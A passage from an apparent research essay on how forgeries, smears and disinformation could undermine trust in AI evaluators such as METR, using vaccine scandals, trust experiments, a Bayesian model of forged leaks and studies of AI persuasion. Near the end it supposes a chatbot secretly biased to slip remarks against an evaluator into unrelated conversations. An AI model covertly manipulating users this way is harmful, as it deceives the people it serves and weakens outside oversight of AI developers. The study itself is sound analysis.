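The closest parallel to an attack on an AI evaluator is the theft from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union. In December 2020, while reviewing the first COVID-19 vaccines, the EMA disclosed that hackers had broken in. Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna acknowledged that the hackers had accessed documents from their applications, according to RAPS (2021), a society for regulatory professionals.

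In January 2021 some of the files appeared online. Security Affairs reports that security firms found them on underground forums. The files included internal emails from November about the vaccine reviews, and EMA said the thieves had manipulated some of the emails "in a way which could undermine trust in vaccines".

The agency later explained that the individual emails were authentic, but the thieves had selected them from different people's mailboxes, combined them and added titles. That is milder than rewriting a document, and closer to Climategate with misleading headings added. Some of the content was also worth knowing. The BMJ, a medical journal, reported that in November the regulators had worried because early commercial batches of Pfizer's vaccine contained less intact RNA, its active ingredient, than the batches used in trials. EMA said the company had dealt with the problem before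 the vaccine was authorized. People who found the files on a forum could not tell a real concern from one that the thieves had created by rearranging emails.

EMA never publicly named a culprit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Leaked #COVID19 Vaccine Data “Manipulated” to Mislead Public* suggested that a state might be responsible, since Russia and China both had rival vaccines, but that motive doesn't establish who did it. The Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant later reported, citing unnamed sources, that Russian and Chinese spies had broken into the agency in 2020.

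Nobody seems to have measured whether the leak discouraged anyone from getting vaccinated. That would have been hard, because Europe had so few doses in early 2021 that most people could not yet accept or refuse one.

### The influencers who went public

Fazze, a marketing agency that operated mainly from Russia, ran two campaigns against Western vaccines. According to Facebook's *July 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021), its fake accounts spread memes in November and December 2020, aimed mostly at India and Latin America, claiming that AstraZeneca's vaccine would turn people into chimpanzees. The claim was absurd but started from a fact, since the vaccine uses a virus that originally came from chimpanzees.

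In May 2021 Fazze shifted its attacks to Pfizer's vaccine, circulating a 12-page document that it said hackers had stolen from AstraZeneca. A table in the document supposedly showed a much higher "casualty rate" for Pfizer's vaccine than for others. BBC journalists found that the table combined figures from different sources and took them out of context. Facebook could not find out how Fazze got the document, so it is unclear whether someone forged all of it or built it around real AstraZeneca material. Fazze's articles about the "leak" appeared on three websites within about 90 minutes, and a second batch then cited the first as a source.

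The campaign drew little attention. In one week of December, Instagram users made about 10,000 posts with its hashtags, but its posts got only around 1,000 likes in total. An English-language petition got about 550 signatures. Fazze mainly hoped to reach people by paying influencers, reportedly 2,000 euros each, but the campaign was exposed when the YouTubers Mirko Drotschmann in Germany and Léo Grasset in France published the offers instead of accepting them. Influencers in Brazil and India posted the material, then deleted it when journalists contacted them.

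Facebook removed 308 accounts and banned Fazze, but could not establish who had hired it. Both campaigns coincided with decisions by drug regulators, which suggests that the client wanted to influence those decisions. If so, the first campaign failed, because India, Argentina and Brazil all authorized AstraZeneca's vaccine within weeks. An article in The Guardian, excerpted by the Social Science Research Council, argued that Americans should not blame Russian trolls for vaccine misinformation, because most of it was homegrown.

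### The US military's campaign against Sinovac

The US military ran the largest of the three known covert campaigns. A Reuters investigation, republished by TimesLIVE as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), found at least 300 accounts on X that posed as Filipinos. Almost all were created in the summer of 2020, and many used a slogan that means "China is the virus". They called Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines fake. Other military accounts told Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that China was hiding pork gelatin in its vaccines. Sinovac, the Chinese manufacturer, said it used no pork products, and many Islamic authorities held that a life-saving vaccine was permissible even if it contained pork gelatin.

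Chinese officials had already suggested, without evidence, that an American soldier brought the virus to Wuhan. US commanders also feared that China's gifts of medical supplies would win over the Philippines. "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud," one officer told Reuters. At least six senior State Department officials objected. In the summer of 2020, Facebook warned the Pentagon that Facebook staff had easily spotted the accounts. The White House did not order the military to stop until spring 2021, and some deceptive posts continued into that summer.

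Attribution is unusually firm here. In a June 2024 document that Reuters reviewed, the Pentagon told the Philippine government that it had questioned Sinovac's safety and efficacy, and admitted "missteps". But a spokesman said an initial review had found that the military was not responsible for the posts Reuters had quoted (The Star, *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort*, 2024). He declined to say whether contractors were responsible.

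The campaign's effect is much less certain. The accounts together had tens of thousands of followers, but Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or refused a vaccine because of them. Joel Schectman, one of the Reuters reporters, told Democracy Now! that the impact was impossible to measure. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of the country's 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and President Rodrigo Duterte was threatening to jail those who refused. The Center for Global Development's *It’s Time to Ban Intelligence Operations from Interfering in Public Health* points out that for most of that year the choice was Sinovac or nothing, so the potential harm was large. But doses were also scarce, many Filipinos distrusted China over disputed waters in the South China Sea, and an earlier vaccine scare had already shaken their confidence.

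### Andrew Wakefield's paper

In February 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and 12 coauthors published a paper in The Lancet, a leading medical journal, about 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders. The parents of eight of the children connected the start of symptoms with the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). The authors wrote that they had not proved a link, but Wakefield told a press conference that children should have the three vaccines separately.

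In 2004 the journalist Brian Deer revealed that Wakefield had been taking money from lawyers who hoped to sue the vaccine's manufacturers. Ten of his coauthors then withdrew the suggestion of a link. The General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, ruled in January 2010 that Wakefield had acted dishonestly. The Lancet retracted the paper the next month, and the council struck him off the medical register in May. Deer later compared the published case histories with the children's medical records and found that the two did not match.

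In the mid-1990s, about 92% of children in England had received the MMR vaccine by their second birthday. By 2003–04 only 80% had, and coverage did not return to its old level until the early 2010s. England and Wales had 56 confirmed measles cases in 1998 and 1,370 in 2008. An outbreak around Swansea in 2012 and 2013, with more than 1,000 reported cases, mainly affected young people who had missed the vaccine as small children during the scare.

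Uptake of other childhood vaccines fell only slightly over the same years, so families had not stopped going to the doctor. The timing also shows that the paper alone did not cause the fall in MMR uptake. Much of that fall came in 2001 and 2002, when newspapers and television were reporting the supposed link most heavily, and uptake began to recover after 2004, six years before the retraction.

Wakefield published false data in the paper and hid a financial interest, so it shares some features with a reputational attack. But he has always insisted that he was right about the vaccine, and his main offense was scientific misconduct. Few hired campaigners could have matched his credibility as a hospital doctor writing in The Lancet.

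### The CIA's sham vaccination drive

Economists have especially good measurements of the trust lost after a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ruse in Pakistan. In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad and wanted DNA from the children there. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who organized a hepatitis B vaccination drive as cover. The health workers he hired did not know its purpose. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and The Guardian revealed the ruse on July 11.

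The Pakistani Taliban already preached that vaccines were a plot to sterilize Muslims. After the revelation, they also issued religious edicts saying that vaccinators might be spies, which had been true at least once. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, tried to measure the combined effect of the revelation and the propaganda.

Simply comparing vaccination before and after July 2011 would have mixed the scandal with everything else that was changing in Pakistan. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann instead made two comparisons at once, a method that economists call difference-in-differences. They compared children born after the revelation with children whose parents had probably made up their minds before it. They then compared that change between districts where Islamist parties had done well in the 2008 election and districts where they had done badly, because parents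 in the former were likelier to hear the Taliban's message and believe it. In simplified form, the estimate comes from this equation:

*vaccinated* = β × (*born after* × *Islamist support*) + *controls*

"Vaccinated" is 1 if an interviewer saw the dose recorded on the child's vaccination card and 0 otherwise. "Born after" is 1 for children born after July 2011, and Islamist support is the district's vote share, measured in standard deviations. The controls remove lasting differences between districts and anything that affected all children born in the same month. β is the extra change in vaccination associated with each additional standard deviation of Islamist support.

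The data covered 18,795 young children. For each standard deviation increase in a district's support for Islamist groups, vaccination rates fell by 5.8 percentage points for polio and 5.4 for measles. In districts at the 90th percentile of support, rates fell by 23% to 39%, depending on the vaccine, relative to districts at the 10th. For some vaccines, the rate fell about 3 percentage points more among girls than boys, which fits the rumor that the vaccines were meant to sterilize girls.

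Several checks support the result. Before the revelation, vaccination trends were similar in the two kinds of district. Official records show that changes in the number of vaccination drives were also similar, so the fall probably came from parents' refusals. Militants killed 70 health workers in a campaign that started in July 2012, but the main sample contains only children born before then and excludes the tribal areas with the worst violence.

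The study can't show how much vaccination fell in Pakistan as a whole. If parents everywhere had lost trust equally, the controls would have absorbed the change and β would have been zero. It also can't cleanly separate the effect of the CIA's ruse from that of the Taliban's propaganda. Vaccination fell more where more people got their news from religious leaders and other informal sources, even though the mainstream media had covered the ruse well. This suggests that the propaganda mattered a lot, but the survey of people's news habits dates from 2013, when the scandal might already have changed them.

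Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann also found that each additional standard deviation of Islamist support was associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district, an increase nearly as large as the average. This evidence is weaker because they had figures for only four years and had to count all of 2011 as after the revelation.

Most of the people who lost trust had never met Afridi's team, and the polio program they turned against had played no part in the ruse. AI evaluators could lose trust in the same way. If an intelligence agency used a safety test as cover for copying a company's secrets, other companies would have reason to keep honest evaluators out, and anyone who wanted them kept out could cite a real case. In Pakistan, vaccination partly recovered among children born after mid-2012, when vaccinators began bringing in religious leaders who endorsed the vaccines.

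### Japan and the HPV vaccine

Japan had an even steeper collapse without any known deception. In April 2013 it added the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer, to its routine program for girls. The media soon reported on girls who had developed pain, seizures or trouble walking after the injection. In June the health ministry stopped actively recommending the vaccine, though girls could still get it free. The symptoms were real, but studies in Japan and elsewhere did not find that the vaccine had caused them.

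*Human Papillomavirus Vaccination by Birth Fiscal Year in Japan* (Yagi, Ueda and colleagues, 2024) found that 72% of girls born from 1994 to 1999 had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than 5% of those born from 2000 to 2003. The share of seventh-graders getting their first dose fell from about 65% in 2012 to about 12% in 2013 and 0.25% in 2014.

Distrust is only part of the explanation, because the ministry's decision also changed what families heard from officials. In 2020, while the recommendation was still suspended, the ministry asked local governments to mail information about the vaccine to eligible girls. First doses among tenth-graders, who were in their last year of eligibility, rose from about 1% in 2019 to 9% in 2020 and 20% in 2021. Some families had evidently missed the vaccine because they hadn't noticed it was on offer, rather than because they had refused it.

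The suspension lasted almost nine years. Hokkaido University's *HPV vaccine hesitancy in Japan could result in 5,000 additional death* describes how Kate Simms and colleagues modelled its consequences. They compared Japan's actual coverage between 2013 and 2019 with a hypothetical 70%, and estimated that the shortfall would cause 24,600 to 27,300 extra cases of cervical cancer and 5,000 to 5,700 extra deaths over the lifetimes of women born between 1994 and 2007.

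These are forecasts, since most of the women were under 30 when the model came out, and later vaccination and screening could prevent some of the deaths. Early evidence is consistent with them. *Can Catch-Up Vaccinations Fill the Void Left by Suspension of the Governmental Recommendation of HPV Vaccine in Japan?* reports that women who reached vaccination age during the suspension had more infections with the two most dangerous types of the virus, and more abnormal screening results at ages 20 and 21. The government resumed its recommendation in April 2022. If girls kept accepting the vaccine at that year's rates, Yagi and colleagues calculated, coverage would level off at about 43%.

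### Dengvaxia and a real risk

In 2016 the Philippine government began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new dengue vaccine from the French company Sanofi. In November 2017 Sanofi itself announced, correctly, that the vaccine could raise the risk of severe dengue in people who had never had dengue. The World Health Organization later estimated that, over five years, there would be about five more hospital admissions for every 1,000 vaccinated people who had never been infected, and about 15 fewer for every 1,000 who had. More than 800,000 children had already received at least one dose, most of them without a test for past infection.

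The government suspended the program, and parents had good reason to be angry. Politicians and the media then greatly exaggerated the danger. The Public Attorney's Office blamed the vaccine for children's deaths based on autopsies that medical experts disputed. *Proceedings of the second annual dengue endgame summit* summarizes a talk by the physician Hoe Nam Leong, who said that there was a lot of disinformation about the risk and that nobody had properly evaluated many of the deaths.

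The distrust spread to vaccines that had nothing wrong with them. *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*, a study of Philippine television, notes that the country was among the ten most confident in vaccines in 2015. In surveys by the Vaccine Confidence Project, a research group in London, the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines were important fell from 93% that year to 32% in 2018. According to *Messy but worth it*, refusals contributed to measles outbreaks in 2019 and led the country to lose the polio-free status it had held for 19 years. The country's vaccination program had other problems, including interrupted supplies, so the scare doesn't account for all the missed doses.

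Sanofi's announcement is an extreme example of the harm disclosure can do, though an unusual one, because staying silent would have put more children at risk. Some of the damage came from the government vaccinating hundreds of thousands of children before anyone knew how the risk differed between them. Some scientists had warned about this beforehand. An AI company that found a dangerous flaw in a model already in wide use would face a similar problem.

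### From refused doses to distrusted evaluators

The large, well-measured falls in vaccination all followed a scandal or scare that journalists or officials publicized nationwide, and in Pakistan and the Philippines the core of the story was true. The three covert campaigns have no comparable measurements. Nobody knows which people saw Fazze's memes or the Pentagon's posts, so their vaccination records can't be compared with other people's. *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia*, a 2026 review, has the same problem with ordinary misinformation. One of its Philippine studies surveyed 157 people who had all been vaccinated, so it could not show how many others a rumor had kept from getting vaccinated.

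*Social Media and Vaccine Hesitancy* (2020), by Steven Wilson and Charles Wiysonge, compared countries by experts' ratings of how much foreign disinformation each one faced. Each extra point on a five-point scale was associated with a drop in vaccination coverage of about 2 percentage points a year. But countries that attract foreign disinformation often have weak governments and internal conflicts, which also disrupt vaccination. The ratings covered foreign disinformation in general, not just campaigns about vaccines.

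Covert campaigns may therefore be weak unless they have a real scandal to exploit, as the Taliban did. Alternatively, some may have done serious damage that nobody could measure. The vaccine evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, although the first is better supported because Fazze's campaign got only a handful of likes.

The figures also can't be applied to AI, because declining a vaccine is a personal choice. A mother in Pakistan who distrusted the vaccinator could refuse the vaccine for her child, and a survey could later record the missed dose. Few people can act directly on distrust of an AI evaluator. A voter who thinks METR is corrupt can do little about it, unlike the companies, donors, lawmakers and employees that METR depends on. An evaluator could therefore lose the trust of millions of people without any effect on its work, and a few executives could end that work even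 if the public still trusted it.

Japan is probably the most useful comparison for this reason. A handful of officials, under pressure from alarming stories, withdrew their support for a vaccine that was still free and available, and first doses almost stopped. They called the suspension temporary. A government that stopped relying on an AI evaluator while it investigated an accusation might also intend a short pause, but it would have no count like missed doses with which to measure the harm.

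## Experiments on accusations, forgeries and denials

Experimenters can randomly choose who reads an accusation and then ask everyone the same questions, which the people who investigated Fazze's campaign could not do. But the experiments are less realistic, since participants usually read a few sentences about a stranger, answer at once and never hear the other side. The accusations were also aimed at nuclear plants, invented research findings, government software and retired politicians, so applying the results to AI companies or evaluators takes some guesswork.

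### Whether trust is easier to lose than to gain

*Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) tested the idea, now known as the asymmetry principle, that bad news about an institution lowers trust more than good news raises it. Slovic and his colleagues gave 103 college students 45 short, made-up news items about a nuclear power plant. The students rated how much each item would change their trust in the plant's managers. Some items came in opposing pairs, such as good and poor record keeping.

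*A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reexamines these ratings, which ran from −7 to +7. On average, the bad items lowered trust by 4.73 points and the good ones raised it by 3.07. Falsified records and employees drunk on the job lowered trust the most. The item that raised it the most was a local board with the authority to close the plant, a power that METR doesn't have over any AI company.

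The students were only predicting how they would react to events that had not happened. Many people also already disliked nuclear power, so they may have found bad news more convincing because it fitted what they believed. To test this, White and Eiser told some participants that 12 events had happened in the nuclear industry and others that the same events had happened in the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news had a larger effect than good news for the nuclear industry, but the reverse was true for the pharmaceutical industry. Studies of food additives found the same pattern. Bad news had more effect for artificial colorings, mainly among people who already disliked them, while good news had more effect for vitamins.

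Other surveys found an asymmetry, but most leave this question open. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. British opinion had turned against such food by then, so this could be another case of people accepting news that suited them. *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations* (Conchie and Burns, 2008) found results consistent with the asymmetry among 393 student nurses asked about how managers handled risks at work. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) found in two surveys that the effect depended both on the news and on how much people already trusted nuclear managers. Those who trusted the managers gained more trust from good news, while those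 who distrusted them found bad news more informative.

White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, found that bad news outweighs good news more for single events, such as an accident, than for standing policies, such as careful staff training. In Slovic's data, a bad event lowered trust by 5.10 points and a good event raised it by only 2.50, while a bad policy lowered it by 4.35 and a good policy raised it by 3.64. In a small follow-up study on a scale from −3 to +3, good and bad policies moved trust by 1.69 and 1.68 points, but a bad event still had nearly twice the effect of a good one. A forged leak or fake incident is a bad event, and a target that answers it with one good test result is offering the kind of good news that raises trust least.

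Changes in trust after real events also suggest that it is sturdier than the saying implies. Shortly before the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people in Britain about nuclear power, including their views on an existing plant about 16 kilometers from where they lived. When the researchers contacted them again after the disaster, opinion had moved only modestly against nuclear power, and people's earlier attitudes still strongly predicted their new ones. Trust can also recover quickly. Surveys analyzed in *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* show that British trust in the people who manage biotechnology's risks fell between 1996 and 1999, after a run of bad publicity, then rose sharply by 2002.

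The asymmetry holds for some institutions and some kinds of news, but not all. Much depends on what the audience thought before, which fits the very different reactions of conservatives and liberals to the stolen climate emails. An attack on an AI company would probably do the most damage among people who already dislike the company. The effect is harder to predict for an evaluator that most people have never heard of, because they have no earlier opinion to defend.

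### Which accusations against scientists work

Someone who can't show that a finding is wrong can attack the person who made it. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds of personal attack, first with 439 American college students and then with 199 adults from 39 states.

Participants read scientific claims credited to named researchers, such as the claim that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowered the risk of some cancers. The claims were fictional or so obscure that participants were unlikely to have a view about them already. Six claims appeared alone, and another six came with a sentence of criticism. Each participant saw one example of every kind of criticism. They rated how strongly they favored or opposed each claim on a six-point scale. The table shows the average loss of support compared with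 the same claim appearing alone.

| Criticism | Loss among students | Loss among adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The study had a serious flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Investigators found that the scientist had fabricated data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Investigators found that the scientist had fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial interest in the result | 0.59 | 0.83 |
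| The scientist's degree came from a university with very low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The first four criticisms all worked, none reliably better than the others. Their effects ranged from 0.39 to 0.65 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers varied), which psychologists usually call moderate. Neither of the last two had a reliable effect. Adding fraud to a flawed study didn't strengthen the effect, perhaps because participants had already stopped trusting the claim.

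Participants had reason to be suspicious. Someone who has fabricated data may do it again, and a consultant paid by the manufacturer has an incentive to praise its foot powder. But a conflict of interest doesn't show that a result is wrong, and in this experiment it did as much damage as a fault in the research itself. If readers treat AI evaluators the same way, an attacker could do as much damage with one true sentence about METR's free computing credits as by showing that METR had designed a test badly, and writing the sentence would be far easier.

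Attacks on competence were surprisingly weak, given that even an honest evaluator can miss a danger if it is incompetent. Gyges's doubt that METR has enough staff to check Anthropic is a criticism of this kind, and it might persuade fewer people than his remarks about friendships and money. However, the experiment didn't cleanly compare attacks on integrity with attacks on competence, because the fraud charges came from the ethics committee of the National Science Foundation, a US government research agency, while the charge of sloppiness was unattributed gossip. A specific, well-sourced example of incompetence might have worked much better.

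Barnes and colleagues also presented every accusation as a fact, so their results show only what an accusation does once people accept it. An attacker must first get people to believe it, and the study didn't measure how many would if it came from an anonymous account or a politician they disliked. The accused scientists had no supporters and no chance to reply, and nobody asked participants a week later whether they remembered the accusations.

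### Whether blame spreads to other systems

A fake incident at one AI company could hurt its competitors as well. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) studied a related spillover in 13 experiments with 3,724 people. Most were about mistakes in handling public benefits. Participants read that either an algorithm or a person had made the mistake, then estimated how likely another algorithm or another person was to make one.

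One of the stories came from a real case in Arkansas, where an algorithm cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Some of the 205 participants read the true version, and others read that a person had made the decision. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read about the algorithm rated the chance that an algorithm in Kentucky would make wrong calculations at 5.32. Those who read about a person rated the chance that a person in Kentucky would do so at 4.84. The gap was similar, at about a third of a standard deviation, in a sample of 300 people matched to the US population and among 202 people with a background in computing or high technology.

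Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as much alike. To test this, they told some participants that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms and that the algorithms had little in common. The expected chance of a second failure then fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 that participants gave for a person. The gap also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision.

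The effect on trust looked much larger in an experiment with 200 people, where the failure involved a police department's attempts to prevent child abuse. Participants then rated their trust in a different police department, which used either an algorithm or a person for the same job. They rated the department with the algorithm 2.52 out of 7 and the one with the person 4.02.

That figure is easy to misread, because every group in the experiment read about a failure. People may distrust a police department that uses an algorithm to protect children even if they have never heard of such an algorithm failing. The main results have the same problem. They show that people expected more trouble from a second algorithm than from a second person, but not how much the first failure had lowered their opinion of the second algorithm. The experiment on dissimilar algorithms is better evidence that blame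 spreads, because describing the algorithms as different removed most of the gap.

The damage also depends on whether people blame the software or the company. In another experiment, 299 people rated the chance of a second failure at 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. The results suggest that a story about "an AI" causing harm could damage the whole industry more than a story about executives covering it up, so a fake incident might hurt an AI company's competitors more than a forged memo from its chief executive would. Nobody in these experiments rated an outside evaluator, so the results don't show whether people would also blame one that had tested the system and found no problem.

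Spreading the blame is sometimes reasonable. Government agencies often buy or build quite different algorithms, so an error in Arkansas may be little evidence of a problem in Kentucky. But frontier developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so a real failure at one company is some evidence about the others. A fake incident would exploit this inference by giving people false evidence.

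### False denials of real scandals

A forger can also help a guilty party by making real evidence easier to deny. Political scientists tested such denials in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. They used four real cases of a politician saying something offensive or embarrassing. Two were Democrats and two were Republicans, and none was still in office or running for it.

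Participants either watched a video of the remarks or read a report based on it. Some then saw a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. In one version the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in another the politician blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters. A comparison group saw no reply. Everyone then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or give money to the politician.

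When people had read about the scandal, the politician's lie raised support across the experiments by 0.17 standard deviations if the politician appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 if the politician blamed opponents. In the first experiment, the share of readers who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even members of the other party became somewhat less hostile.

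The lie mostly failed when people had watched the video. Only one of four comparisons found a gain. It was 0.14 standard deviations, and it came when the politician blamed opponents in an experiment run just after the 2022 elections. People may trust what they see, but the wording of the lie also differed. The politician in the video had to claim that it was a deepfake (a convincing fake video made with AI), which may sound less likely than a misreported quotation. Most evidence about what happens inside an AI company consists of memos, test reports, logs and messages. If the results carry over, a company would find these easier to disown than a recording.

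It is less clear why the lie worked. The earlier experiments found no reliable change in how many people believed the story. The last one used a plainer question, whether the politician had "really said" the words. Among people who saw no reply, 44% believed so, compared with 36% and 35% of those who saw the two denials. Some people may have liked the politician more for fighting back, whether or not they believed the denial.

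Another of the experiments, with 2,996 people, compared a politician's possible replies to a true story. Falsely calling the story misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologizing, so the politician did slightly worse by admitting the truth than by lying. But calling it misinformation was not clearly better than a plain denial that never mentioned misinformation. Public figures have always been able to deny things, so the gain may have little to do with modern worries about fakes, though those worries may also have made plain denials more believable.

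The theory of the liar's dividend is about people who judge a real scandal after seeing a series of forgeries, but no participant did that. The experiments are therefore good evidence that false denials can help the accused, but weak evidence that they help more when forgeries are common. The scandals tested were also mild, the reply came immediately, and in most cases no journalist contradicted it. A company accused of hiding a dangerous failure would have fewer loyal supporters than a politician, and its denial would be checked much more closely.

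### How forgeries weaken real evidence

The theory can be worked out with Bayes' rule, which gives how much new evidence should change a belief. The rule compares how often the evidence would appear if the belief were true with how often it would if the belief were false.

Suppose a reader is 70% sure that an AI lab is honest. If the lab is dishonest, there is a 50% chance that a real document exposing it will leak. There is also a probability *f* that forgers will invent a damaging document, whether the lab is honest or not. The reader can't tell a forgery from a real leak.

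An honest lab has nothing to leak, so a damaging document about it appears with probability *f*. A dishonest lab escapes only if there is no real leak and no forgery, which has probability 0.5 × (1 − *f*). A damaging document therefore appears with the remaining probability, which is 0.5 + 0.5*f*. Bayes' rule then gives the reader's new belief:

P(honest, given a document) = 0.7*f* ÷ [0.7*f* + 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5*f*)]

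The formula is easier to follow with 2,000 imaginary labs, 1,400 honest and 600 dishonest. If *f* is 0.05, forgers target 70 of the honest labs. Real documents leak from 300 of the dishonest labs, and forgers target 15 of the other 300. That makes 385 labs with a damaging document, of which 70 are honest. A reader who sees such a document should therefore lower their belief that the lab is honest from 70% to about 18%.

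If *f* is 0.5, forgers target 700 honest labs. Among the dishonest labs, 300 have real leaks and another 150 have only a forgery. Of the 1,150 labs with a document, 700 are honest, so belief in a lab's honesty falls only to about 61%. A real leak that would have sharply lowered belief when forgeries were rare therefore has little effect when they are common.

| | Forgeries rare (*f* = 0.05) | Forgeries common (*f* = 0.5) |
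| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief after a damaging document | 18% | 61% |
| Belief if no document appears | 82% | 82% |
| Average belief in an honest lab | 79% | 72% |
| Average belief in a dishonest lab | 49% | 66% |

The last two rows average over the cases where a document appears and where none does. Readers trust honest labs about 30 percentage points more than dishonest ones when forgeries are rare, but only about 5 points more when forgeries are common. The forgers lower trust in honest labs a little and raise trust in dishonest ones a lot, even if they meant to hurt every lab equally. Average trust across all the labs stays at 70%, so a poll about "AI companies" could show none of the damage.

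All of this assumes that readers know how common forgeries are. If forged documents suddenly appeared against half of the honest labs while readers still thought *f* was 0.05, readers would cut their belief in each of those labs to 18%. Honest labs would suffer first, and dishonest ones would benefit only once the public had learned to doubt leaks. Readers could also overestimate *f*. A guilty lab could try to persuade them that forgeries are common when they are rare, much as the politicians in the experiments said that nobody could tell what was true.

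The result also changes if someone can check the documents, as Casey Newton did with the forged papers about a delivery app. If checkers reject nine out of ten forgeries and no real leaks, a forgery rate of 0.5 falls to an effective rate of 0.05. A document that passes the check then cuts belief to 18% again. Real checkers would make mistakes in both directions, and all the numbers in this example are invented. Real readers start from very different beliefs about AI companies, and the studies of nuclear power suggest that many would accept or dismiss a document according to those beliefs.

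### How much AI could add to an attack

Attackers can use AI to forge documents and also to argue with people individually, which once required a person for every conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, involving 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned bonuses for success. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate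 experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write at human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. Sockpuppets on X usually write short replies, so AI would lose much of this advantage there. But an AI that only matched a trained debating champion would still be valuable to an attacker, who could run thousands of conversations without hiring anyone.

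*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found large effects. In two experiments with 19,145 people, AI models from four companies persuaded people better than standard campaign advertisements did. Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

These results come from study volunteers, so they don't show what a developer or hacker could achieve by secretly biasing a chatbot to slip remarks against METR into conversations about other things. If chatbots persuade mainly by giving information, a passing remark should change fewer minds than a long discussion, though many small remarks over several months might add up.

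AI may also be better at creating doubt than at restoring confidence. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which an AI system tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs but never more confident, and the effect lasted up to 21 days. If trust in evaluators works the same way, AI would help attackers more than defenders. But some participants may have started out so sure of their views that they had little room to become surer.

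Apart from the test of donations to Save the Children, these AI experiments measured political opinions, which people may have held for years. Trust in an obscure evaluator might be easier to change. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among participants who knew less about the issue, and few people know much about METR. An attacker would still have to find people willing to spend a quarter of an hour discussing it. The lawmakers, donors and executives whose opinion of METR matters most are also unlikely to resemble online study volunteers, and many have advisers who could check a chatbot's claims.

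## Field evidence from incident reporting systems

The records of aviation and medical reporting systems show what people do when misplaced trust could harm them. A pilot who reports a mistake may be risking a license, while volunteers in an experiment risk nothing by saying whom they trust.

Modern aviation reporting began with the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountaintop on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington on December 1, 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

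An incident report can prevent an accident only if someone notices the problem and decides to report it, the people who receive the report believe it, and the lesson reaches others who could make the same mistake. In 1974 only the last step failed, but an attack on trust could disrupt any of them. If a smear persuades a company to shut out evaluators, fewer people will be looking for problems. Employees who expect their reports to leak may not file them. Forgeries make true reports harder to believe, and a discredited agency's warnings may go unread.

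### Confidentiality and limited immunity in American aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend American pilots' licenses. It recognized that this power would discourage people from trusting a reporting program, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA therefore pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has run it since 1976.

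Pilots who report get limited immunity. Under the terms in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but will not impose a fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
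- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it

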